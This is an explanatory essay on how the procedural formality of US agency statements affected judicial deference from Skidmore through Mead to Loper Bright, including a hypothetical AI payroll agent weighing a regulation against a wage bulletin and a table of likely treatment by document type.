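# Procedural formality as a signal of how much authority an agency's reading of the law deserves

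## The forms in which agencies state what the law means

Federal agencies in the United States issue many statements about the meaning of the statutes they carry out. Some follow a public process that lasts for years, while others are letters from one official to one company. Procedural formality is the degree to which the process an agency used to adopt its reading of the law was elaborate, public and costly. From 2001, when the Supreme Court decided *United States v. Mead Corp.*, until 2024, procedural formality did much to determine whether a court had to accept an agency's reasonable reading or could prefer its own.

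The Congressional Research Service's *Chevron Deference* (2017) explains that an agency has to interpret a statute to exercise power under it, because it must work out what the statute requires of it and where its power ends. For example, the Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal wage law, entitles many employees to overtime pay, so someone has to decide which hours count as work. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Skidmore v. Swift & Co* (1944) concerned seven men at a meat-packing plant in Fort Worth, Texas, who agreed to stay in or near the company's fire hall three and a half to four nights a week, after their day shifts, in case of an alarm. Alarms were rare. The men slept or amused themselves, and the company paid them for each alarm they answered. The statute does not settle whether they were working while they slept, but the Administrator of the Wage and Hour Division, the official who enforced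 the Act, needed an answer to decide which employers to take to court.

The legal status of an agency's interpretation depends on the form in which the agency issues it. *Re-Reading Chevron* (Merrill, 2021) describes the usual hierarchy, in which the Constitution ranks above statutes, and statutes rank above agency regulations and orders. Agencies also issue nonbinding statements of policy or interpretation, which tell the public how they intend to regulate. A regulation or order normally has the force of law, meaning that it binds people outside the agency as a statute would. Agencies have this power only through delegation, in which Congress grants them the power to settle a matter that the statute leaves open.

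### Rules and formal hearings

Notice-and-comment rulemaking is the most public of the procedures in common use. The agency may start with unstructured conversations or a petition from a member of the public. It may also publish an Advance Notice, which invites the public to help shape a rule the agency has not yet drafted (Federal Register, *The Rulemaking Process*, 2013). Section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (the APA), the general statute on how agencies act, sets out the compulsory steps (reproduced in National Archives, *Administrative Procedure Act*). The agency publishes a notice of the proposed rule that identifies its legal authority and gives either the proposed terms or the subjects and issues involved. Interested people may then submit written data, views or arguments, and the agency may choose to allow oral presentations. After considering these submissions,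 the agency issues the final rule with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose, normally at least thirty days before the rule takes effect.

A rule of this type binds everyone who falls within its terms, including people who never heard of the proposal. One example is the fishing rule behind the U.S. Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). In 2013, a regional council proposed that if federal money ran out, fishermen should pay for the observers who sail with them to collect data. The National Marine Fisheries Service approved the change by rule in 2020. It estimated that an observer could cost a herring boat up to $710 a day and cut the owner's annual returns by as much as 20 percent. The procedure also constrains the agency. The Harvard EELP's *EELP Regulatory Process Summary* (2025) notes that an agency must generally follow the same procedure to amend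 or repeal a rule as it used to issue it.

Lawyers call notice and comment "informal rulemaking", although the word "informal" appears nowhere in section 553 of the APA. The label distinguishes it from trial-like rulemaking, which *The Rediscovered Stages of Agency Adjudication* (2022) traces to sections 556 and 557. Agencies rarely use the trial-like process, and *A Brief Overview of Rulemaking and Judicial Review* (Garvey 2017) reports that they issue the vast majority of their rules through the "informal" one. But notice and comment is elaborate compared with issuing an opinion letter, so it counts as a formal procedure here. An "informal interpretation" is a reading that an agency states without notice and comment or a formal hearing.

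Agencies also decide individual cases. The Congressional Research Service's *Informal Administrative Adjudication* defines agency adjudication as action with the force of law that resolves a claim or dispute between specific individuals. Formal adjudication most resembles a trial, and an agency has to use it only where a statute requires a decision "on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing", in the words of the Open Casebook's *APA §§ 554, 556, 557*. Under Title 5, §554, of the United States Code, the parties may submit facts and arguments and try to settle. If they do not settle, an official takes evidence and normally writes the first decision. That official generally may not discuss disputed facts in private, and may not work under the agency's investigators or prosecutors.

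Such a hearing produces a reasoned written decision. The decision binds the parties, but its reading of the statute can also affect others, since the agency will probably apply the same reading to the next employer or licensee. The National Labor Relations Board, which oversees union organizing, makes much of its policy through such decisions. In a 1940s case, before the APA, the Board had to decide whether the people who sold Hearst newspapers on the street were "employees" under the labor statute. They were called newsboys, though the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) notes that they were grown men. The Board held that they were employees, which gave them the chance to bargain collectively with the publisher.

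### Letters, manuals and briefs

Most agency decisions in individual cases involve no trial-like hearing. These decisions are called "informal adjudication", though definitions of the term vary slightly. The Congressional Research Service uses it for every adjudication outside the APA's formal hearing provisions. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure, defines the term more narrowly. Its *Best Practices for Adjudication Not Involving an Evidentiary Hearing* (2023) limits it to disputes between private parties and the government that officials decide with no legal duty to hold an evidentiary hearing. Under either definition, the procedure varies a great deal from one agency to another. An official may only read a file and write to the applicant, and the decision binds that applicant.

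Agencies commonly state what the law means in ruling letters. An importer who does not know which tariff classification applies to a product, and therefore what duty is payable, can ask the customs authorities, and an officer replies in writing. Other importers may be able to read the letter later, but nobody invited them to comment on it, and it does not bind them. The name of a document is an imperfect guide to whom it affects, however, and some rulings reach further. A federal statute requires state and local governments to act on applications for wireless towers within a "reasonable period of time". The Federal Communications Commission interpreted that phrase as a specific number of days in a declaratory ruling, a type of decision meant to clear up legal uncertainty.

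Like a ruling letter, an opinion letter is an official's answer to someone who has described a situation and asked the agency how the statute applies, but it does not settle a claim. Agencies often publish these letters so that others in the same position can use them. The agency gives no public notice before issuing one, and no one, including the person who asked, has to follow it. The Congressional Research Service recounts that in *Christensen v. Harris County* (2000), the Supreme Court grouped opinion letters with policy statements, agency manuals and enforcement guidelines, all of which lack the force of law.

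Unlike letters, which address particular situations, manuals and guidance documents are general. An agency writes a manual for its own staff, who may have to follow it at work, and a guidance document for the people it regulates. It can issue either without notice and comment because section 553 exempts "interpretative rules" and "general statements of policy." Jordan observes in *Rulemaking* that these exceptions cover the vast majority of agency statements, so someone looking up an agency's reading of the law will mostly find informal interpretations.

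The Wage and Hour Administrator's Interpretative Bulletin No. 13 was a fairly careful document of this sort. It dealt with time that employees spend idle but on call, and the Administrator rejected any rule that would count all or none of it as working time. He gave examples of people whose idle hours an employer could leave out, such as a telephone operator who has the switchboard in her own home and ordinarily sleeps for several hours undisturbed, and the watchman of a lumber camp in the off season. For other cases, his test considered how free the employee is to pursue personal activities while idle and how many consecutive hours the employee remains on call without active work.

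None of the Administrator's examples matched the men in the fire hall. He gave his view on them in a brief, the form with the least procedure behind it. Government lawyers write a brief for one pending lawsuit and file it with the court, and its reading of the law may appear nowhere else. This was an *amicus curiae* brief, which comes from someone who is not a party to the case. The Administrator argued that the men's sleeping and eating time should not count as work but that the rest of their time on call should. The brief bound nobody, including the court.

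### From Skidmore to Loper Bright

The men had lost in the lower courts, where the trial judge thought that such pleasant activities could not be work. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in 1944, holding that waiting time may or may not be working time depending on the facts, and sent the case back. It also said that the Administrator's opinions do not bind courts, and that he does not reach them by hearing two opposing sides. They still deserve respect, because he forms them in the course of official duty and with more specialized experience and wider investigations than a judge is likely to have. How much respect depends on the thoroughness of his consideration, the soundness of his reasoning, his consistency over time and whatever else gives an opinion "power to persuade, if lacking power to control". This graded respect is called Skidmore weight. Procedure can affect it, for example as a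 sign of thoroughness, but Justice Jackson wrote for the Court that the lack of an adversary trial was no reason to withhold respect.

Forty years later, the U.S. Supreme Court adopted a much stronger rule in *Chevron U. S. A. Inc. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (1984). The case arose from amendments to the Clean Air Act that required permits for new or modified "major stationary sources" of air pollution in areas with poor air quality. The parties disagreed about whether a source was each smokestack or the entire plant. The Environmental Protection Agency chose the plant in a 1981 regulation, so a company could replace one piece of equipment without meeting the permit conditions as long as the plant's total emissions did not rise. Justice Stevens wrote that a court should first ask whether Congress had directly addressed the precise issue. If it had, the court had to follow Congress's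 answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept the agency's answer if it was permissible, even if the court would have read the statute differently itself. *Mead* later limited this rule, known as Chevron deference, largely to readings backed by formal procedure.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority that the APA requires judges to use independent judgment on questions of law, even when a statute is ambiguous. They may still consult an agency's reading and give it weight under *Skidmore*. Where the best reading of a statute is that Congress delegated a choice to the agency, a court respects the delegation, determines its limits and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. The majority added that earlier decisions upholding particular agency actions remain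 good law, including *Chevron*'s own holding on stationary sources.

### Binding force and evidential weight

Employers and importers, like judges, routinely have to decide how much weight to give an agency's reading of the law. They usually do so with no lawsuit pending or expected, and some now delegate the decision to software. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions for someone, so it must at times decide what the law allows. Suppose a home-care company has such an agent prepare its payroll. The company's employees look after elderly people and often sleep at the client's house. Before it can pay anyone, the agent has to determine whether federal overtime rules cover these employees and, if so, whether the hours they spend asleep count as hours worked.

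The agent will find a different type of document on each point. The wage law exempts certain employees who provide "companionship services" to people who cannot care for themselves because of age or infirmity, and it lets the Secretary of Labor define that phrase by regulation. The majority in *Loper Bright* cited this provision as an example of express delegation. On the first point, the agent therefore finds a regulation that went through notice and comment. Suppose that on the hours of sleep it finds only a bulletin like the Administrator's.

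The binding force of these documents is easy to confuse with their evidential weight. A reading has binding force if a person or agent must comply with it, right or wrong, until a court or the agency sets it aside. Its evidential weight is how much its existence should raise one's confidence that it is correct.

The regulation has binding force. If the employees fall outside the Secretary's definition, the company owes them overtime, whatever the agent thinks "companionship" means. *Loper Bright* has not changed this for the person doing the payroll, because it governs how courts decide a challenge to a rule. A company that disregards the rule in the meantime takes the risk that a challenge will fail.

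Suppose a department's definition of a statutory term is two years old and reversed an earlier one, and that both went through notice and comment. The new definition binds just as firmly as the old one did. But it is fairly weak evidence of what the statute best means, because the same department used the same procedure to reach the opposite reading, and both can't be the best reading of an unchanged statute. In 1980, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency issued a regulation that ruled out the plantwide definition of a source in areas with poor air. In 1981, after a new administration took office, the agency adopted that definition for those areas, although the statute had not changed.

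One could reply that where Congress has left the choice to an agency, there may be no single best definition, in which case a change of mind is no sign of error. That seems right, though the agency could still be wrong about whether it stayed within the limits of its delegation. The reply also does not apply when the regulation has no authority over the question at hand. If the company also operates in a state whose own wage law uses the words "companionship services" without defining them, and the state has not adopted the federal definition, the Secretary's regulation does not bind anyone under the state law. It can only give the agent evidence of what the phrase means, and that evidence is weak because of the reversal.

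The bulletin, by contrast, does not bind the company, and a court may reject it. But if the Wage and Hour Division has taken the same view of sleeping time for decades, based on thousands of investigations, and has given its reasons, an agent that began with no firm opinion should become a good deal more confident that the view is correct. The reasons are much the same as those the Court gave in *Skidmore*. If the agent discounted the bulletin because it was issued without public comment, it would be disregarding the better of the two pieces of evidence.

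The bulletin also matters to the company as a practical guide to how the enforcing office will apply the law, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted of the original. An employer may follow it simply to stay out of court, even while doubting that the office has the law right.

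## How Mead sorted agency readings by procedure

*Chevron* concerned a regulation, and the Supreme Court did not say which other agency statements courts had to accept on the same terms. Over the next sixteen years the Court mostly applied the rule to regulations and to agency decisions in individual cases, and occasionally to a letter or a brief. It first limited the rule to certain kinds of statements in *Christensen v. Harris County* (2000), a dispute about time off.

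### An opinion letter to Harris County

The Fair Labor Standards Act lets a public employer compensate overtime with paid time off, up to a cap. The employer must pay cash for overtime beyond the cap and for any unused hours when an employee leaves. Harris County, Texas, worried about the cost and wanted to make its sheriff's deputies use up their hours. It asked the Wage and Hour Division whether it could, and the Acting Administrator replied in an opinion letter that it could do so only if the employees had agreed beforehand. The county went ahead without an agreement, and the deputies sued. The Federalist Society's *Christensen v. Harris County* recounts that they won in the trial court, lost on appeal, and then lost 6–3 in the Supreme Court.

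The federal government sided with the deputies. In its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioners*, the Department of Justice noted that the Department of Labor had issued both regulations and opinion letters relevant to the question. The U.S. Supreme Court held that Chevron deference applies to a reading in a regulation, but the Labor Department's regulations did not address compulsory time off. An opinion letter did, but five justices held that it deserved respect only so far as it was persuasive, and they found it unpersuasive.

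Justice Scalia (2000), in *Christensen v. Harris County*, voted for the county because he thought the Department's reading unreasonable, but he disagreed with the majority about how much deference the letter deserved. In his view, Chevron deference was unavailable in only three situations: the statute was clear, the responsible agency had not interpreted it, or the interpretation was not the agency's official position. He argued that courts had no reason to give Skidmore weight in those situations either. He doubted that one letter from an acting administrator could establish the Department's official position. He thought the amicus brief could, because the Solicitor of Labor had signed it, and he would have given the position Chevron deference based on the brief alone.

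In *Christensen v. Harris County* (2000), Justice Breyer dissented from the result but defended *Skidmore* weight. He thought a court may listen to an agency because of its experience. In his view, *Chevron* had added a separate reason, that Congress sometimes gives the agency the power to decide, and the agency's experience still counts when a court doubts that Congress gave it that power. Scalia thought courts were wrong to entertain that doubt, since *Chevron* presumed that the agency administering a statute should resolve every ambiguity in it. A year later, in *Mead*, eight justices took a position close to Breyer's.

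### The day planners

*United States v. Mead Corporation* (2001), a U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned the duty on day planners imported by the Mead Corporation. The planners were ring binders with a calendar, pages for daily notes and an address section. The tariff schedule put a duty of 4 percent on "diaries, notebooks and address books, bound", though the Government's brief, the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Mead Corp*, gives the rate as 3.2 percent. "Other" articles were duty-free, and the Customs Service repeatedly classified day planners as "other" between 1989 and 1993. In January 1993 its headquarters changed position in a ruling letter that classified Mead's planners as bound diaries, with little explanation.

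Mead protested, and in October 1994 Customs headquarters replied with a much more detailed letter. The Oxford English Dictionary defined a diary both as a record of the day's events and as a book with printed dates for daily memoranda and jottings. Customs relied on the broader definition because it matched trade usage. To show that a ring binder is "bound", it cited the international explanatory notes to the tariff, which mention fittings of metal or plastic.

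The U.S. Customs Service reasoned carefully but was less reliable about its own past. It wrote that it had "consistently determined" that similar articles were diaries, but at least three of the rulings it cited for this came from April 1994, after it had changed its position.

The Court of International Trade, which hears customs disputes, agreed with Customs in 1998 without mentioning deference. The Federal Circuit, which hears its appeals, reversed and gave the ruling letter no weight. The Government then asked the Supreme Court for *Chevron* deference. To explain why the ruling letter deserved more deference than the opinion letter in *Christensen*, it argued that Congress had expressly authorized regulations for issuing "binding rulings" on imports. On this argument, Customs had used the format Congress chose, whereas the Department of Labor, which wrote the opinion letter, had not.

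### Two conditions for Chevron deference

Justice Souter, writing for the majority, held that an agency's reading qualified for Chevron deference only if Congress had delegated to the agency the power to make rules with the force of law and the agency had used that power in adopting the reading. A reading issued only in a letter could therefore fail to qualify even if the agency had ample rulemaking power. An agency without that power, such as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission under the main statute on employment discrimination, could not qualify however much care it took.

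Congress seldom says that an agency may settle the meaning of an unclear phrase, so courts had to infer delegation from other evidence. Souter found "a very good indicator" of delegation in a statute that authorizes the agency to make rules or decide cases through the process that produced the reading. He reasoned that when Congress provides for a fairly formal procedure that promotes fairness and deliberation, it probably expects the result to have legal effect. In support, he included a footnote listing nineteen rulemaking cases and eight adjudications in which the Court had applied *Chevron*.

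Souter did not make formal procedure a requirement. Other comparable evidence of congressional intent could also show that Congress had delegated authority, and the lack of notice and comment did not decide the case against Customs. His example was a 1995 decision in which the Court gave Chevron deference to a letter from the office of the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks. He attributed that deference to a long tradition of deferring to the Comptroller's deliberate conclusions about banking law.

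To decide whether an agency had used its delegated power, the Court looked at what the agency did before issuing the reading and how it treated the reading afterwards. Inviting public comment was evidence that the agency was making law, and so was treating the result as binding on people who had not been involved. In both inquiries, procedure was evidence about delegated power rather than the criterion itself, which left room for argument about every document between a full rule and an ordinary letter.

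Souter found that Customs did not meet the delegation requirement because nothing in the statute suggested that Congress wanted classification rulings to have the force of law. He granted that the statute used the words "binding rulings", but the phrase covered rulings made before goods enter the country, and the letter on Mead's planners was not one. In any case, a ruling can bind the parties to one import without making law for others. Congress had also told the Court of International Trade to decide these disputes on its own record and allowed it to consider new grounds. Souter thought that scheme was hard to reconcile with a duty to accept the agency's answer.

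Customs also failed to show that it had used any lawmaking power. It did not generally invite comments on ruling letters. It treated each letter as binding only on itself and the importer who received it, and only until it gave notice of a change. Its regulations warned other importers not to rely on the letter. Forty-six offices issued between 10,000 and 15,000 of these letters a year, most with little or no reasoning. Souter called it "self-refuting" to suggest that officials intended to make law at that rate.

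Unlike most Customs letters, the one about Mead's planners came from headquarters and explained its reasoning at length. This did not help Customs, because no statute distinguished headquarters letters from the rest. The Court ranked documents by type, so a well-reasoned letter ranked no higher than a two-line one.

The majority's treatment of a 1993 amendment fits poorly with the rest of its reasoning. The amendment, which took effect too late for this case, requires Customs to invite comments before it modifies or revokes a ruling that has stood for sixty days. If providing for comment suggests that Congress wants the result to have legal force, the amendment should have been some evidence of that intent, at least for the rulings it covers. Souter answered that Congress could not have meant to create a patchwork in which only some classification rulings had the force of law. That is a plausible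 guess about Congress, but it shows how flexible the inference from procedure to delegation could be.

### What the ruling letter received instead

The Supreme Court rejected the Federal Circuit's view that the letter deserved no weight. *Chevron* had left *Skidmore* in place, so Customs could still claim respect in proportion to the letter's power to persuade. Souter thought the agency had something to offer on a detailed tariff and a subtle question, and he named the writer's thoroughness, logic and expertness and the letter's fit with earlier rulings as possible grounds for respect. He also included formality among the factors courts had traditionally weighed. Skipping public comment could therefore count against an agency twice, first when a court decided whether to grant *Chevron* deference and again when it assessed how persuasive the agency's reading was.

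The case went back to the Federal Circuit, where Customs lost again. In *The Mead Corporation v. United States*, Judge Rader (2002) listed the Skidmore factors and acknowledged the agency's expertise and its consistency since 1993. He then used dictionaries to define a diary as a record of past events with room for fairly extensive notes. The planners did not meet that definition because the space under the heading "Appointments" was for brief entries, such as a dentist's appointment, with two blank lines beside each hour, or four shorter ones in the largest model.

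Customs and the trade court had relied on older cases that defined "diary" more broadly. Rader gave those cases limited weight because they arose under earlier tariff schedules that did not distinguish diaries as finely from similar articles. He also held that "bound" means permanently fastened, as in bookbinding. The agency's definition accepted almost any fastening, and he thought this excluded the unbound diaries that the tariff's wording implies.

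These were largely the conclusions the same court had reached in 1999, when it gave the letter no weight. Rader did not say how far any Skidmore factor had moved him, so it is hard to tell what the agency gained from the Supreme Court's correction. Customs would probably have won under *Chevron*, because a dictionary supported its definition and a specialist court had adopted it, which makes the definition hard to call unreasonable. If that is right, Mead escaped the duty because Customs had stated its view in a letter rather than in a more formal document.

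### Justice Scalia's rival test

Scalia, the only dissenter in *Mead*, would have kept the presumption that Congress wants the agency to resolve ambiguities. He would have applied it to any reasonable reading that represented the agency's official position, meaning the considered judgment of its central management, approved at the highest levels. The director of one branch of Customs headquarters had signed the ruling letter, but Scalia thought its position was official because the Solicitor General, who represents the Government in the Supreme Court, had since defended it in a brief that the Treasury's general counsel also signed.

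Souter replied that a test based on whether a ruling was official would have to account for 10,000 "official" rulings a year. Scalia agreed that most of those would not qualify, because senior officials had not approved them. Souter pointed out that, on this view, the duty to defer arose only when senior officials decided to defend the ruling, so the courts would be deferring to the brief. Scalia accepted this and compared the brief to a new rule issued while an appeal is pending, which the higher court must consider even though the lower court could not.

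Justice Scalia's test, proposed in dissent, is easier to apply than the majority's, but it lets an agency gain Chevron deference in the middle of a lawsuit, after its opponent has already acted. He answered that courts should not defer to positions invented to excuse past conduct, and nobody accused Customs of inventing one.

The dissent is stronger on the connection between procedure and legal authority. Formal adjudication, the most elaborate procedure an agency uses, is modeled on the trial court, yet appeals courts do not defer to trial courts on questions of law. A trial-like hearing exists to produce a closed record for finding facts, and Scalia argued that this purpose has no bearing on who should have the final say on what a statute means. The majority did not reply directly. It said generally that formal procedures promote "fairness and deliberation". That may be true of a hearing,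 but trial courts are also fair and deliberate, and they receive no deference on legal questions.

Scalia found similar difficulties elsewhere. Congress usually permits agencies to make rules through notice and comment without requiring it, so an agency may instead develop its policy case by case. He thought it implausible that Congress meant an agency to keep control over an ambiguity only if it chose notice and comment. The APA also exempts rules on grants and benefits from notice and comment, and an agency that used the exemption would apparently forfeit Chevron deference for those rules. Some statutes require a cabinet secretary to make a decision personally but prescribe no procedure. Under the new test, a court might owe that decision no deference, yet owe Chevron deference to a decision that no superior chose to review by an administrative law judge, the official who conducts an agency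 hearing.

Souter responded to these examples by saying that Congress confers power in many ways and that courts should adjust their deference accordingly. He wrote that Scalia preferred to "limit and simplify". The open-ended part of the test could cover the secretary's decision. A court might treat Congress's naming of the secretary as a comparable sign of delegation, though it would then no longer be relying on procedure.

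Scalia also criticized the fallback, Skidmore weight, as an empty truism, because any sensible judge takes account of what experts think. Blackman (2011), in *Kasten v. Saint Gobain on Skidmore and Chevron*, reproduces a later footnote in which Scalia called the doctrine incoherent. He argued that deferring means putting another's judgment above one's own, whereas a judge persuaded by the agency simply agrees with it.

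He was right about the word "defer". But if a judge is still undecided after reading all the arguments, the fact that an experienced agency has long held one view may be a good reason to lean towards it. Giving the agency's view this evidential weight requires neither submitting to it nor already agreeing with it. In *Mead* the majority said only that Justice Jackson's practical criteria were better guides than words like "authoritative" and "official".

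### Confusion, more rules and frozen law

Scalia predicted "protracted confusion" because he believed lower courts could not know what would count as some other indication of congressional intent. Souter conceded that the boundary was not sharp, but he thought judges could make reasoned choices, using *Chevron* as an example of when to defer and *Mead* as an example of when not to.

Scalia's dissent also predicted an artificial growth in rulemaking. Agencies can rarely choose formal adjudication, because a statute has to provide for it, so notice and comment would be the only reliable way to secure Chevron deference. Scalia expected agencies to abuse that process, an objection Souter did not answer. An agency could rush out a vague rule, earn Chevron deference for it, and supply the real content later by letter, because courts at the time also accepted an agency's reasonable reading of its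 own regulations, even one that appeared only in an informal document.

Scalia worried most that the decision would freeze the law. Under *Chevron*, an agency could change its reading as long as each version was reasonable, as the Environmental Protection Agency had done with "stationary source". Once a court decided for itself what a statute meant, giving the agency's reading only *Skidmore* weight, precedent would fix that meaning, and even a later rule could not change it. Scalia thought it bizarre that this would happen only because a lawsuit reached the courts before the agency made a rule. He foresaw the reply that an agency might override the court by readopting its reading through notice and comment, but he thought that would be worse because it would let an agency reverse a court's judgment.

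The majority did not address the point in 2001, but four years later, in *National Cable & Telecommunications Association v. Brand X Internet Services*, the Court adopted the solution Scalia had rejected. An agency whose reading qualified for *Chevron* deference could depart from an earlier court's reading unless that court had found the statute unambiguous. This greatly weakened the prediction while *Chevron* lasted, but it had the drawback Scalia had named, and he dissented again.

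A court's reading can last a long time when nobody uses that route, as happened with the word "diary". In 2024 the Court of International Trade classified a spiral-bound planner as a diary, reasoning that diaries may look forward as well as back. Judge Chen (2025), in *Blue Sky The Color of Imagination, LLC v. United States*, reversed because the Federal Circuit had already decided in 2002 that a diary is retrospective. He wrote that the lower court was not free to reopen the question, even if it found the earlier analysis incomplete. The case supports Scalia's point about the durability of precedent more than his complaint about agencies losing control, because Customs had not tried to return to its old definition. It had classified the planner as "other", and the importer wanted it treated as a calendar.

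### How the Court adjusted the test

The Court's first major adjustment came within a year, in *Barnhart v. Walton* (2002). Cleveland Walton, a teacher, lost his job because of mental illness and was able to work again after eleven months. The Social Security Act required an impairment expected to last at least twelve months, and the agency read this to mean that the inability to work must also last that long. The agency had adopted this reading in a regulation after notice and comment, but Walton objected that it had done so only recently, perhaps because of the litigation. Breyer, now writing for the Court, replied that the agency had held the view for decades and that its earlier use of less formal means did not automatically disqualify the reading from *Chevron* deference.

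Breyer gave five reasons for deference: the question was a small gap within a larger scheme, the agency had relevant expertise, the question mattered to running the program, the program was complex, and the agency had considered the matter carefully over a long period. None of these is a procedure, and several resemble the *Skidmore* factors. Since the regulation had gone through notice and comment, the Court could have reached the same result without them. Lawyers could therefore dispute whether Breyer had changed the test or merely added reasons in an easy case.

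A judge applying Breyer's list to the customs letter could have argued for either outcome. The meaning of "diary" is a small gap in a complex tariff, and Customs has the expertise to fill it. But the agency had reversed itself in 1993, so it could not claim long and consistent consideration, and classifying one kind of stationery is hardly central to collecting import duties.

By this time a court had to decide whether *Chevron* applied at all before it reached the two steps. Thomas Merrill and Kristin Hickman named this question "step zero" in *Chevron's Domain* (2001), which Souter cited in *Mead*. Cass Sunstein popularized the term in *Chevron Step Zero* (2006). He treated *Christensen*, *Mead* and *Barnhart* as a trilogy, and saw in them a long dispute between Scalia and Breyer over what *Chevron* had done. Scalia thought it had established a general rule that replaced inquiry into each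 statute. To Breyer, it summarized the older practice of asking case by case whether Congress would want courts to defer.

Sunstein thought Breyer's view was prevailing and had made judicial review needlessly complicated. He wanted courts to resolve most doubts at step zero by applying *Chevron*, which already protected people against unreasonable agency readings. This would have reduced the confusion Scalia described, but also removed most of the advantage *Mead* gave formal procedure.

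*Long Island Care at Home v. Coke* (2007) concerned a regulation whose label did not match the procedure used to issue it. In 1975 the Department of Labor had extended the "companionship services" exemption discussed in the payroll example to workers like Evelyn Coke, who were employed by outside agencies. The Department had placed the regulation under the heading "Interpretations", and an appeals court concluded that it was only an interpretive rule and denied it Chevron deference.

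The Supreme Court reversed unanimously. Breyer wrote that the Department had put the rule through full notice and comment, focused directly on the question, and used the rule to settle important rights and duties within its delegated authority. In those circumstances, courts should ordinarily assume that Congress wanted them to defer. The Court therefore gave more weight to how the agency had made and used the rule than to the title the agency had chosen.

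*Coke* also lends some support to Scalia's warning about informal explanations of formal rules. The Department resolved an apparent conflict between the 1975 rule and another of its regulations in an internal memorandum that it seems to have written because of the lawsuit, and the Court accepted the explanation. But the rule was decades old and quite specific, so nobody could say that the Department had written it vaguely to fill it in later.

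In *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016), the Department of Labor lost Chevron deference even though it had used notice and comment. The case concerned whether the overtime exemption for certain car dealership employees covered service advisors, who talk to customers about repairs. The Department had treated them as exempt since 1978 and proposed a rule in 2008 to confirm this, but its final rule in 2011 did the opposite, with almost no explanation. Justice Kennedy wrote for the majority that a court could not give Chevron deference to a rule so poorly explained. Dealerships had arranged their pay around the earlier position for decades, so the Department owed them a reasoned explanation for the change.

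The Court sent the case back for the lower court to interpret the statute without that deference. When the case returned in 2018, five justices interpreted the exemption themselves and held that it covered service advisors. After *Encino*, completing notice and comment was not enough to earn deference unless the agency had also considered the matter and explained its decision, which is the purpose of those steps.

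### From the form of a document to its treatment

The table below shows how courts were likely to treat an agency's reading of a statute between *Mead* in 2001 and the end of Chevron deference in 2024. It covers only ambiguous statutes that the agency administered. Several rows remain uncertain because the *Mead* majority left the test open. Scalia pointed out, for instance, that the Supreme Court had not made clear whether "adjudication" included informal adjudication.

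Briefs are particularly hard to classify. In a 1989 pension case, the Court had given Chevron deference to a reading that appeared only in an amicus brief and several opinion letters. Souter never expressly overruled that decision, but he plainly disliked deferring to a brief. He also cited a 1988 case as an example of courts treating an agency's reading with near indifference. In that case, the agency had first offered its interpretation while defending itself in court. An amicus brief that restates a long-held view in someone else's lawsuit deserves more deference than that, and under *Mead* it most naturally received Skidmore weight.

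| Form of the document | Likely treatment under *Mead* | How settled |
|---|---|---|
| Rule issued after notice and comment | Chevron deference | Settled, unless the procedure was defective, as in *Encino* |
| Rule labelled interpretive but issued after notice and comment | Chevron deference, if it fixed rights and duties within delegated authority | Largely settled by *Coke* |
| Decision after formal adjudication | Chevron deference, where the agency had power to make law in this way | Largely settled |
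| Decision after informal adjudication | Chevron deference or Skidmore weight | Uncertain: the majority did not say which kinds of adjudication it meant |
| Rule exempt from notice and comment, such as one on grants or benefits | Chevron deference or Skidmore weight | Uncertain: Scalia raised the problem and the majority did not resolve it |
| Decision that a statute assigns to a cabinet secretary personally | Chevron deference or Skidmore weight | Uncertain: depended on finding some other sign of delegation |
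| Letter from the Comptroller of the Currency's office on banking law | Chevron deference | Fairly settled for deliberate conclusions; uncertain how far other agencies could rely on the example |
| Long-standing informal reading on a technical point | Skidmore weight, possibly Chevron deference | Uncertain after *Barnhart* |
| Customs ruling letter | Skidmore weight | Settled by *Mead* |
| Opinion letter | Skidmore weight | Largely settled by *Christensen*, though *Barnhart* left room for exceptions |
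| Policy statement, manual or enforcement guideline | Skidmore weight | Largely settled, with the same room for exceptions |
| Amicus brief stating the agency's considered view | Skidmore weight, possibly Chevron deference | Uncertain: the 1989 pension case pointed one way and the reasoning in *Mead* the other |
| Brief in which an agency first states a reading to defend its own conduct | Little or no weight | Largely settled before *Mead* |

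## How courts applied the test, and what the counts show

Under *Mead*, how much deference a court owed an agency's reading of the law depended largely on the form of the document containing it. If lower courts applied the test consistently, and if deference affected results, agencies should have won more often with rules than with letters. Most of the evidence comes from the thirteen federal courts of appeals, because the Supreme Court hears so few cases. *Two Faces of Chevron* (2007) reports that by March 2007 the courts of appeals had cited *Chevron* in 4,386 decisions and the Supreme Court in 177. No court of appeals has to follow another, so each could apply *Mead* in its own way until the Supreme Court settled the question.

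### Disagreements over the middle forms

Bressman (2005), in *How "Mead" Has Muddled Judicial Review of Agency Action*, checked Scalia's prediction of confusion by reading the opinions in which courts of appeals claimed to follow *Mead*. Four years after the decision, she found no clear answer on when an agency could get Chevron deference for anything less formal than notice and comment or a formal hearing. Courts took inconsistent approaches, and many found ways to avoid the question. Others used *Mead* more broadly than she thought the Supreme Court had intended. Vanderbilt Law School's *2005 Vanderbilt Law Review Article by Lisa Bressman Cited in Scalia Opinion* quotes her later judgment that Scalia "had really understated the problems created by Mead."

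Immigration was one area of disagreement. A single member of the Board of Immigration Appeals, which hears appeals from immigration judges, often decides a case for the whole Board. Barnett and Walker (2017) report in *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* that the courts of appeals split over whether to give these decisions Chevron deference, and most refused. *Mead* offered some support for both positions. In favor of deference, the decision ends a trial-like proceeding, and Congress gave the Attorney General, for whom the Board acts, power to settle questions of immigration law. Against deference, one member's unpublished decision normally does not bind the Board in later cases, and the Court in *Mead* had counted a similar limit against the customs letters.

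Wadhia and Walker (2021) doubted that immigration agencies should make policy by deciding cases. They argued that rulemaking better fits the reasons for Chevron deference, which include deliberation and political accountability as well as expertise.

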